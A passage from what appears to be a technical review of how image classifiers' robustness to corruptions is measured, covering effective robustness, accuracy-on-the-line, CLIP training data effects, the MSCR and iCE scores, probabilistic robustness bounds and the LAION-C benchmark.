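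The eight networks fit neither of the simpler rules. If the drop were constant, each extra point of clean accuracy would bring one extra point of corrupted accuracy, but on the fitted curve it brings about 0.8 points near AlexNet and 1.6 near ResNet-50. As clean accuracy rises along this curve, the drop therefore widens at first and later narrows, with no change in effective robustness. If retention were constant, the gain would be only about 0.4 points near AlexNet and 0.55 near ResNet-50. Scoring these networks by retention therefore credits the more accurate ones with robustness that their accuracy already explains.

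Effective robustness has the advantage that its rule comes from data, but it makes an assumption of its own. A rising line on logit axes implies that corrupted accuracy approaches 100% as clean accuracy does, which cannot be true when fog is thick enough to hide the object. The line may fit existing networks well, but extrapolating far beyond their range is risky.

An effective robustness of +5 means that a model classifies five more of every hundred corrupted images correctly than an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy would. Calculating the model's error rate therefore also requires the ordinary network's predicted accuracy on those images.

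### When the points form a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) checked how widely the pattern holds by training more than 3,000 models on several kinds of pictures. The models included both older methods, such as nearest neighbours, and modern networks. On many tests, all the models fell on a single line, and changing the training time, the settings or the amount of training data only moved a model along that line.

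They explain the line with a simple case. Suppose there are two classes, whose pictures form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the clouds. Its accuracy is $\Phi(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $m$ is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. Now let the data change so that the distance between the clouds is multiplied by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$. For every classifier $m$ becomes $(\alpha/\gamma)m$, and so

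$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1).$$

All flat boundaries then lie on one line, whatever their accuracy. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, has nearly the same shape as the logit. The change may also push the clouds in a random direction, but in many dimensions this push is almost certain to be nearly parallel to any given boundary, so it does little harm.

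The argument fails if the change alters the shape of the clouds. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gaussian noise adds equal variation in all of them. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can then lose very different amounts of accuracy, depending on which directions they rely on. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. For fog, the line accounts for 99% of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.99$), but for Gaussian noise it accounts for only 44%. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it covers only one kind of corruption and doesn't predict which others will fit.

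Accuracy on corrupted pictures follows a linear trend with clean accuracy more closely on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version, and Miller and colleagues leave the reason open. Still, the fit in the ImageNet testbed is much looser for corruptions than for ImageNet-V2. Xception and FixResNet-50, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for larger test pictures, are both standard models with clean accuracies of about 79%. Their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 differs by 0.7 points, but on corrupted pictures Xception gets 51.7% right and FixResNet-50 gets 43.3%.

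Xception and FixResNet-50 are not among the eight networks used to fit the line above, and neither has had any special training for robustness. Their effective robustness relative to that line is +3.9 and −4.9. AugMix's +5.2 is barely outside this range, whereas the +15.5 for DeepAugment and AugMix together is clearly outside it. Effective robustness also depends on which networks are used to fit the line, and leaving out VGG-16 lowers AugMix's figure from 5.2 to 4.4. Published figures for effective robustness to corruptions should therefore be accompanied by the names of the networks used in the fit and how far they scatter around the line. AugMix's gain of 9.2 points over the same network without it doesn't depend on the line.

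Averaging over severities can hide further differences. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels and found that the models' ranking changed with the level. A model could lie above the line for mild corruption and below it for severe corruption, which a single line fitted to the average would not show.

In some settings there is no useful line. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals' samples, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models with better clean accuracy do worse on shifted data. Subtracting a prediction based on clean accuracy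 would help little in the first case. In the second, the line would slope downward, so a model with better clean accuracy could score well despite doing worse on shifted data than less accurate models, as long as it did better than the line predicted.

The method needs to be checked separately in other fields before it is used there. Windmann and colleagues found that forecasting models can rank differently on clean data and under their worst sensor fault. For vision-language models, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. Corrupted accuracy may still be predictable in that benchmark, because robustness measured as a drop or a ratio can be unrelated to clean accuracy even when corrupted accuracy follows clean accuracy closely.

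### Models with different training data

Effective robustness is based on the assumption that every model trained on data similar to the original test set. That was reasonable for the 78 standard models, but it fails for networks such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions on the web and can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet. CLIP models lie far above the line for ordinary ImageNet networks on several natural test sets. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to the kind of data CLIP models trained on. Changing the amount of training data from the same source left effective robustness unchanged, so the amount could not be the cause.

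Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that much of the advantage comes from the choice of clean test. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned web pictures, and tested all of them on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models had higher effective robustness when ImageNet was the clean test, but the order reversed when the clean test was drawn from YFCC.

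The reversal happens because a model does relatively badly on a clean test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts a low accuracy on the shifted data, so the model's actual accuracy looks high by comparison.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use two clean tests, one for each kind of training data, and to fit a plane instead of a line:

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big),$$

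where $x$ and $y$ are the accuracies on the two tests. They applied it to models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (another large set of captioned web pictures) and on mixtures of both. Averaged over four natural test sets, the LAION models' effective robustness fell from 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only clean test to zero with both. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, the share of variation that the fit accounts for rose from 22% to 98%.

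Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the second accuracy largely reveals which data a model trained on, so the plane can account for a difference between the groups that the line couldn't. A stricter test uses models that were not included in the fit. For two CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION, the average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. This supports Shi and colleagues' view that most of the advantage was an artefact, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

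Robustness also depends directly on the contents of the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on different parts of LAION. The model trained on natural photographs had about the same effective robustness on renditions and sketches as an ImageNet network, while the one trained on renditions had more. High effective robustness on a set of drawings can therefore just mean that the model was trained on drawings, much as a good ImageNet-C score can mean that a network was trained on noise. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six sources of training data and found that even the slope of the line varied between them, and that no source was best on every test.

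The method of using two clean tests requires knowing what each model trained on, so evaluators can't apply it to models whose developers keep their training data private. Shi and colleagues' tests all use unmodified pictures, so we don't know whether a plane fits results on corrupted pictures equally well.

### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

A score on synthetic corruptions would be more valuable if it predicted how well a network performs under natural shifts, where the images are unaltered. Taori and colleagues tested this by correlating effective robustness to corruptions with effective robustness to natural shifts across the nonstandard models. The correlation was 0.25 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.06 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. It was 0.02 for ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

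Training with both DeepAugment and AugMix gives an effective robustness of about 15 points on corruptions but −0.1 on ImageNet-V2. Only networks trained on much more data gained consistently on the natural test sets, and not all of those did. On ImageNet-V2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of +2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google pictures had −0.2.

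Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic robustness is "at most weakly predictive" of natural robustness. That is too sweeping for the video tests, where the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.65. The same network combination also has an effective robustness of +11.2 on ImageNet-R. How well corruption scores predict natural robustness depends a good deal on which natural shift is tested.

The relationship between robustness to synthetic corruptions and natural robustness also depends on the corruption. Effective robustness to brightness in the stored files had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes gained nothing on ImageNet-V2 (−0.3). For fog and contrast, the correlation with ImageNet-Vid-Robust was about −0.6, probably in large part because adversarially trained networks do well on that video test and badly on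 fog and contrast. Robustness to a corruption can therefore predict natural robustness, or a lack of it, across a set of networks even when training on that corruption doesn't help.

Laugros and colleagues replied that a better choice of corruptions gives better predictions. They used a clustering program to group corruptions with similar overlap scores. They increased the number of groups until the average correlation between the scores of corruptions in the same group passed 0.5, which happened with six groups.

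They compared their balanced lists, which each contain three corruptions from every group, to two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P measures how often a network's answer changes over sequences of slightly altered pictures. The table gives the correlation, across 21 networks, between each benchmark and the accuracy drop on natural test sets.

| Natural test set | Balanced lists | Better of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P | Worse of the two |
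|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.807 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.785 | 0.920 | 0.857 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

The balanced lists do better on three of the five sets, and both older benchmarks beat them on ImageNet-V2. Laugros and colleagues have no explanation for that exception. With only 21 networks, a correlation of 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the difference in the averages is only suggestive.

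These correlations are far higher than those of Taori and colleagues, mainly because the two studies measure different things. Laugros and colleagues measure drops in accuracy. They note that comparing drops is fair only between networks with similar clean accuracy, and they say their experiments meet this condition. Yet their networks include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures, and networks matching those descriptions have clean accuracies of 62% and 84% in the ImageNet testbed. If more accurate networks lose fewer points on both kinds of test, the drops will correlate even when neither is a good measure of robustness. This doesn't refute the advantage of balanced lists, since all the lists were tested with the same 21 networks, but repeating the analysis with effective robustness would be a fairer reply to Taori and colleagues.

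The same problem affects a more recent study of street scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The synthetic test added ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes pictures at severity 3, and the natural test used ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was mean intersection over union, which measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap.

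| Synthetic test | Natural test | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for bad weather, so researchers do not need to photograph it. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same comparison and reaches the same conclusion. But the scores are not corrected for performance on clear pictures, so a model that is simply better at labelling streets will tend to score higher on both tests. The 0.759 supports using the corruptions to choose between models, but it is weak evidence that they measure robustness to weather.

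The results for single conditions also call for caution. Synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does. A carmaker worried about fog would learn more from a modest number of photographs taken in fog than from the benchmark's fog score.

Synthetic pictures may still be useful for training. *CNS-Bench* fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts its own synthetic pictures and ImageNet photographs. The network became more accurate on a shifted set of real photographs, with no significant drop in accuracy on the original ImageNet data.

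## A noise level taken from the dataset: minimal separation corruption robustness

Benchmark designers usually choose the strength of a synthetic corruption by judgement. This makes an accuracy drop hard to interpret, because some of it may be unavoidable. If fog completely hides a pedestrian, for example, no classifier can detect them. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel and colleagues (2022) instead use the dataset to set the strength. They look for a noise level at which a perfect classifier could still classify every image correctly, so that any accuracy lost to the noise is avoidable.

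Most of them work at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and they are concerned with machinery. European law requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines, including the probability of a hazardous failure. A manufacturer that builds a classifier into a machine therefore has to estimate how often the classifier will be wrong.

### From class separation to a score

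A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Siedel and colleagues define the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one of these numbers (the $L_\infty$ distance). They search the training and test sets for the two closest pictures from different classes, and half the distance between them becomes the noise radius:

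$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \tfrac12\,\min\{\mathrm{dist}(x_i,x_j) : y_i \neq y_j\}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the closest pair is 0.212 apart, which gives a radius of 0.106, or 27 of the 255 steps on the usual colour scale.

The reason for halving the distance comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to show that a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Every picture of another class is at least $2\varepsilon_{\min}$ from the original. If noise moves the original by at most $\varepsilon_{\min}$, the noisy copy is still at least $\varepsilon_{\min}$ from all of those pictures, so it is no closer to them than to its original. A classifier could therefore place its boundaries between the classes so that noise of this size never moves a picture across one.

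The score, minimal separation corruption robustness (MSCR), takes five steps:

1. Measure $\varepsilon_{\min}$ on the dataset.
2. Train the classifier and measure its clean accuracy, $A_{\text{clean}}$.
3. Make $k$ noisy copies of every test picture by shifting each number by its own random amount, drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon_{\min}$ and $\varepsilon_{\min}$.
4. Measure the accuracy on these copies, $A_{\text{noisy}}$, and compute
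$$\mathrm{MSCR} = \frac{A_{\text{noisy}}-A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$
5. Repeat the training and testing several times and average the results.

MSCR equals retention minus one. At zero, the noise causes no net loss. A negative value is a loss, and a positive value means that the classifier does better on noisy pictures than on clean ones. Siedel and colleagues interpret it as "the theoretically avoidable loss (or win) of accuracy due to statistical corruptions". (In the abstract of the workshop version, Siedel and colleagues spell MSCR out as "mean statistical corruption robustness", but it is the same score.)

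### Results on a simple dataset and on CIFAR-10

They first tried MSCR on 4,674 points in a plane, divided into two classes. Their classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They used ten noisy copies per point and averaged over 1,200 runs. For CIFAR-10 they used a wide residual network, one noisy copy per picture and 20 runs. On both datasets they trained several versions of the classifier with different amounts of uniform noise, and expected MSCR to rise with the amount of training noise.

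It did, apart from a negligible dip at the lowest noise level in the plane. These are the CIFAR-10 results for seven of the versions.

| Noise radius in training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 91.7% | 59.3% | −35.4% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 67.5% | −26.5% |
| 0.03 | 91.3% | 74.1% | −18.8% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.4% |
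| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | +2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | +2.7% |

For standard training and for the strongest training noise, the calculations are

$$\frac{59.261-91.681}{91.681}=-0.354 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{84.181-81.989}{81.989}=+0.027.$$

The standard network's −35.4% is a share of its clean accuracy, not a number of percentage points. Its accuracy falls by 32.4 points.

The paper reports 95% margins of 0.020 and 0.003 for these two MSCR values. These appear to be fractions, meaning 2.0 and 0.3 percentage points, because the standard network's noisy accuracy is uncertain by 1.9 points. If so, the margin for the version trained at 0.106 is 0.6 points, and the 0.2-point difference between the two highest scores could easily be due to chance.

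The steady rise shows that MSCR responds to noise training, but this is an easy test because the model versions were trained on the same kind of noise that MSCR uses. Siedel and colleagues say that their validation assumes noise training makes a model more robust, and that this assumption needs further checking. They also checked the score with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training point and should be robust by design. On the plane, it scored higher than the random forest until the training noise became strong enough to mix the classes.

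On the two-dimensional data, the random forest's MSCR ranged only from −0.13% to +0.09%. The noise radius there is 0.004, about 26 times smaller than on CIFAR-10, so the noise does much less harm. MSCR values are therefore comparable between models on the same dataset, but not across datasets.

### The best MSCR belongs to a worse model

The CIFAR-10 network with the highest MSCR, +2.7%, has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. The version trained with a noise radius of 0.07 has a slightly negative MSCR but makes about seven fewer errors per hundred clean pictures and four fewer per hundred noisy ones. A developer who chose between them by MSCR would therefore pick the less accurate network.

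The same thing happens on the plane. The random forest with the best MSCR gets 97.3% of clean points and 97.4% of noisy ones right. Another version, with an MSCR of −0.06%, gets 99.8% and 99.7% right, respectively.

Siedel and colleagues explain positive scores by arguing that misclassified points tend to lie closer to the classifier's boundary than correctly classified ones, so noise corrects more errors than it causes. That may be part of the reason, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest another. The accuracy of the network trained at 0.15 keeps rising as the test noise gets stronger, from 82.0% on clean pictures to 85.4% at 0.15, the level it trained on. The network may do worse on clean pictures because they differ from the noisy ones it trained on, in which case its positive MSCR reflects a weakness on clean pictures as much as a strength on noisy ones.

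Moderate noise training can still help. On the plane, training with a noise radius of 0.007 cut the random forest's clean error from 0.47% to 0.22% and improved its accuracy at every level of test noise. On CIFAR-10, a little training noise raised clean accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, but Siedel and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because 20 runs were too few to rule out chance.

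### Is the loss really avoidable?

The noise radius depends on a single pair of pictures, so one labelling mistake can change it. Yang and colleagues found that the training set of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, contains the same picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. The distance between the two copies is zero, so the radius is also zero. The "noisy" pictures would then be identical to the clean ones, and every classifier would have an MSCR of 0. After removing three of the 73,257 training pictures, including these duplicates, Yang and colleagues measured a separation of 0.094. They had to clean a subset of ImageNet in the same way because three of its pictures appeared twice with different labels.

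Even without mistakes, the closest pair may not be representative of the rest of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a picture to its nearest neighbour in another class is 0.479, more than twice the minimum. The minimum also depends on the number of pictures. Adding pictures can lower it but never raise it, so a larger collection of the same kind of pictures tends to give a weaker noise test.

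A bigger problem is that classes can be separated in a finite sample even when no model can learn to tell them apart in new pictures. Yang and colleagues also measured CIFAR-10 after giving its pictures random labels, and the closest pair with different labels was still 0.098 apart. By the same argument, some classifier could label all these pictures correctly and stay correct under noise of radius 0.049, but no model can learn to predict random labels for new pictures.

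Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove that perfect accuracy is possible on all pictures of the same kind. To show that ordinary networks can at least represent a robust solution, they trained some on the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 99.99% accuracy against an attacker, but the attacker's changes were at most 0.031, less than a third of MSCR's radius.

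Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that a robust classifier can exist and still be practically impossible to learn. In their example, each data point has many large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign gives the class. The large features also determine the class, but only through an arbitrary table with one entry for each combination of values. A classifier can easily learn to use the tiny feature and be right every time, until an attacker sets that feature to zero. To withstand the attack, the classifier would have to learn the table, which doubles in size with every added large feature. With too few training examples, any learning method averages less than 51% accuracy against the attacker, barely better than guessing.

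Their theorem is about attackers, but the example also works for MSCR's random noise. Points from different classes differ in at least one large feature, so they are 2 apart and the noise radius is 1. This noise never changes the sign of a large feature, but it drowns out the tiny one. A classifier that uses the tiny feature would have 100% clean accuracy, about 50% noisy accuracy and an MSCR of about −50%. In theory the whole loss is avoidable, but no method could avoid much of it without seeing a large share of the table. Siedel and colleagues call such a loss avoidable only if the algorithm can learn the exact function, and computing MSCR doesn't test whether it can.

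### Nothing special happens at the radius

Siedel and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in accuracy above $\varepsilon_{\min}$, which might be expected if losses became unavoidable at that point, and found none. The standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declines smoothly as the noise radius grows, from 84.1% at 0.05 to 76.7% at 0.07, 59.3% at 0.106 and 37.5% at 0.15. They conclude that other noise levels would also work for measuring robustness, and recommend that developers who know which corruptions to expect in their application test with those.

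Geometry helps to explain why the change is missing. On the plane, a radius just above $\varepsilon_{\min}$ makes the noise around the closest pair overlap but leaves almost all the other points unaffected. On CIFAR-10 even the closest pair hardly matters. If two pictures differ by $d_i$ in the $i$-th number and the noise radius is $\varepsilon$, the share of one picture's noisy copies that could also have come from the other is

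$$\prod_{i=1}^{3072}\left(1-\frac{|d_i|}{2\varepsilon}\right),$$

provided that no $|d_i|$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$. Suppose the two pictures differ by only five colour steps on average, and the radius is 54 steps, twice $\varepsilon_{\min}$. The share is then at most $(1-5/108)^{3072}$, which is less than one in $10^{60}$. A perfect classifier could still tell the noisy copies apart at double the radius, so the losses there are just as avoidable in theory. Half the distance is the right limit for an attacker, who can move both pictures straight towards each other. Random noise almost never does that.

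Clean errors are avoidable in the same theoretical sense, since Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier with no errors at all is possible. The CIFAR-10 network with the best MSCR gets 15.8% of the noisy pictures wrong, and by this argument all of those errors were avoidable. MSCR still shows a gain because it subtracts clean accuracy. The error rate on noisy pictures alone would fit the description "avoidable" better.

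Finally, a network can improve its MSCR a great deal without coping any better with corruptions such as blur or fog. Siedel and colleagues (2023), whose noise training helped little with other corruptions, also tried the uniform pixel noise that MSCR uses. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, training with this noise at a radius of 0.04 cut the average error on random noise from 53.7% to 37.4% but slightly raised it on the other corruption types, from 46.2% to 47.0%.

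### Noise too faint to see

The 2023 study also introduces a score that gives "avoidable" a firmer basis. If people can't see any difference between a clean picture and a noisy one, human vision itself shows that some general way of recognising objects ignores the noise. The imperceptible corruption error (iCE) is the average increase in error under $n$ such corruptions, relative to clean error:

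$$\mathrm{iCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_i-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Siedel and colleagues use six kinds of random noise, which spread the change over the picture in different ways. For CIFAR-10, one of them shifts each colour value by at most 0.01, which is about two and a half steps and roughly a tenth of MSCR's radius. They chose the strengths by looking at a small set of corrupted pictures, so another group could reasonably choose differently. They call the noise "quasi-imperceptible" and recommend developing the set of noise types further as a minimum requirement for vision models.

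A DenseNet with standard training has an iCE of 17.2% on CIFAR-10, 12.4% on CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on TinyImageNet. The faint noise adds 0.9 errors per hundred pictures on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100, but iCE is higher on CIFAR-10 because clean error there is only 5.4%, compared with 23.2% on CIFAR-100.

Dividing by clean error can also penalise a better model. The table compares standard training on CIFAR-10 with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes to the training images. The last column is calculated from the other two.

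| Training | Clean error | iCE | Average error with faint noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.37% | 17.2% | 6.29% |
| RandAugment | 4.59% | 19.0% | 5.46% |

RandAugment has the worse iCE even though it makes fewer errors with and without the noise, and the noise lowers its accuracy by slightly fewer points. As with MSCR, the clean and noisy error rates are more useful than the ratio.

Training with noise largely removes the problem. On CIFAR-100, most of the networks trained with a single kind of noise had an iCE within one percentage point of zero, though their clean error was 1.6 to 5.9 points higher than with standard training.

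### The probability of failure under stated noise

A manufacturer assessing a machine's risks needs a probability, and MSCR is not one. The noisy accuracy that goes into it is more helpful. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, define the probability of failure as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big(f(x')\neq y\big)\Big],$$

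where $p(\cdot\mid x)$ is a stated distribution of noisy versions of picture $x$. This has the same form as Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness, except that it counts failures and uses one noise distribution instead of a list of corruptions. Under MSCR's uniform noise, the standard CIFAR-10 network has an estimated failure probability of 40.7%, and the version trained at 0.07 has one of 11.7%.

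Estimating this probability takes little computation. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that one noisy copy of each picture was often enough. They point out that although an evaluator might need thousands of noisy copies of a very robust picture to see a single failure, such pictures contribute almost nothing to the total, which comes mostly from the minority that fail often. Errors in estimates for single pictures also tend to cancel out over a large test set. Siedel and colleagues followed them in using one noisy copy per picture for CIFAR-10.

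The two studies also used the same type of network, so their results can be checked against each other. Wang, Webb and Rainforth scaled the colour values differently, and their radius of 0.5 corresponds to about 25 steps, close to MSCR's 27. Under this noise, their standard network's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 57.6%, compared with 91.7% to 59.3% for Siedel and colleagues. Wang, Webb and Rainforth's noise-trained network, like that of Siedel and colleagues, was more accurate on noisy pictures (89.9%) than on clean ones (87.9%).

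More recent work calls this approach probabilistic robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods in 229 models on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for random noise did, although those methods kept higher clean accuracy. Wang, Webb and Rainforth had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where noise training beat adversarial training by about four points under noise.

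The two studies could differ partly in what they count. The formula in *PRBench* counts predictions that match the correct label, but the accompanying explanation describes the probability that a prediction stays unchanged. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 under the formula and 1 under the explanation. Evaluators should state which measure they use, since only the share of correct answers is a success rate.

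The choice of distribution matters at least as much. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested a ResNet-18 that sorts colorectal tissue images into nine classes with 90.7% clean accuracy. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% under changes in colour saturation, 66.0% when the image was out of focus and 40.2% under motion blur. A hospital that knew only the colour saturation figure would badly overestimate the network's robustness to motion blur.

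### What such an estimate guarantees

If the distribution is stated, an evaluator can calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs that choose actions step by step, calculates this limit with the Clopper-Pearson method. The method finds the failure probabilities under which the observed number of failures would not be surprisingly low or high. Its confidence level holds for any sample size and any true failure probability, unlike that of the usual margin-of-error formula, which gives a margin of zero when there are no failures.

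Suppose a classifier gets 3,000 noisy pictures right without a single error. The one-sided 95% upper limit $p$ is the failure probability at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05, \qquad p\approx 0.001.$$

The evaluator can then state with 95% confidence that the classifier fails on at most about one noisy picture in a thousand. If it failed more often, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row would be less than 5%.

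This requires 3,000 independent trials, each with a newly drawn picture and newly drawn noise. Ten noisy copies of each of 300 pictures would not be independent, because results for the same picture are correlated. Testing 3,000 noisy copies of a single picture would give a limit for that picture only. The pictures must also come from the same source as those the model will be used on. The limit applies only to the stated noise, so a limit for uniform pixel noise does not cover fog.

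An average failure probability also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across pictures. A rate of 5% could mean that every picture fails on one noisy copy in 20, or that one picture in 20 always fails. If a camera takes many frames of the same scene, with fresh noise in each, a vote over several frames would fix nearly all the failures in the first case and none in the second. One noisy copy of each picture is enough to estimate the average, but testing several would distinguish the two cases.

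Sampling always leaves some chance that the limit is wrong. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to remove that chance by calculating limits from the network itself. The method replaces each part of the network with simpler functions that lie just above and just below it, and works out how the random input spreads through them. The resulting limits on the distribution of the network's output are guaranteed to hold, and they get tighter as the approximation gets finer. They still depend on the stated input distribution, and making the method work for larger networks remains a task for future research. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use a method that takes less computation and needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Their measure suggests an upper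 limit on a network's mean squared error under noise of a given size, but only with high probability.

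## LAION-C and comparison with human observers

For corruptions stronger than barely visible noise, evaluators need another way to decide how much a model should withstand. ImageNet-C's severity levels don't provide one, because the same level can hide far more of the image in one corruption type than in another.

A newer problem with ImageNet-C is that its corruptions were meant to be new to the model but may no longer be. That assumption was realistic when researchers trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but many current models learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures, plenty of which are blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the web collection LAION-400M and easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions.

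A web-trained model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it saw those corruptions in training, not because it can handle new ones. That may suit a carmaker if the training covered the kind of blur its cameras produce. But such a score is poor evidence of how the model will handle a fault that nobody anticipated.

### How much exposure can explain

The best evidence on exposure to similar images in training comes from drawings rather than corrupted images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) found that LAION-400M contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a common robustness test, while ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP classified up to 69% of the duplicated drawings correctly, compared with 35% of those with no close match.

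They then removed every training picture that was closer to a test picture than any picture in ImageNet's training set was, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell only slightly on most tests, so they concluded that close matches could not explain most of its success.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that this experiment's pruned training set still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. These were not close to any one test picture but had the same style. When the researchers trained CLIP on 57 million pictures with almost no renditions, its accuracy on the rendition tests was 17.8%, compared with 39.6% after training on 57 million random LAION pictures. The model trained with almost no renditions was slightly better on natural photographs, so its training had not simply failed. Replacing 13 million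 of its training photographs with renditions raised its accuracy on the rendition tests to 40.8%.

Removing near copies of the test images is therefore not enough to rule out exposure. Neither study removed blurred or compressed pictures, though, so they don't show how much of an ImageNet-C score comes from exposure. That experiment would be harder because photographs can be blurred to any degree, while drawings are usually easy to tell apart from photographs.

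### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues left the training data alone and designed distortions that web pictures hardly ever contain.

| Distortion | What it does | Mildest and strongest settings |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour | 4 × 4 and 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 4 and 20 blocks |
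| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short strokes | 224 and 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 and 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes small patches of other photographs on top | 100 and 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells in a 14 × 14 grid | 50 and up to 255 brightness steps |

Each of the six distortions has five intensities. Li and colleagues applied all 30 combinations to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which makes 131,040 pictures. The photographs belong to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, because people cannot reasonably choose between ImageNet's 1,000. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

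Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and the vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini, in versions from 2024. Most of the vision models give a probability for each of the 1,000 original classes. Li and colleagues averaged these probabilities within each broad class, because adding them up would have favoured broad classes with many members. They took the broad class with the highest average as the model's answer.

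### Harder or less familiar?

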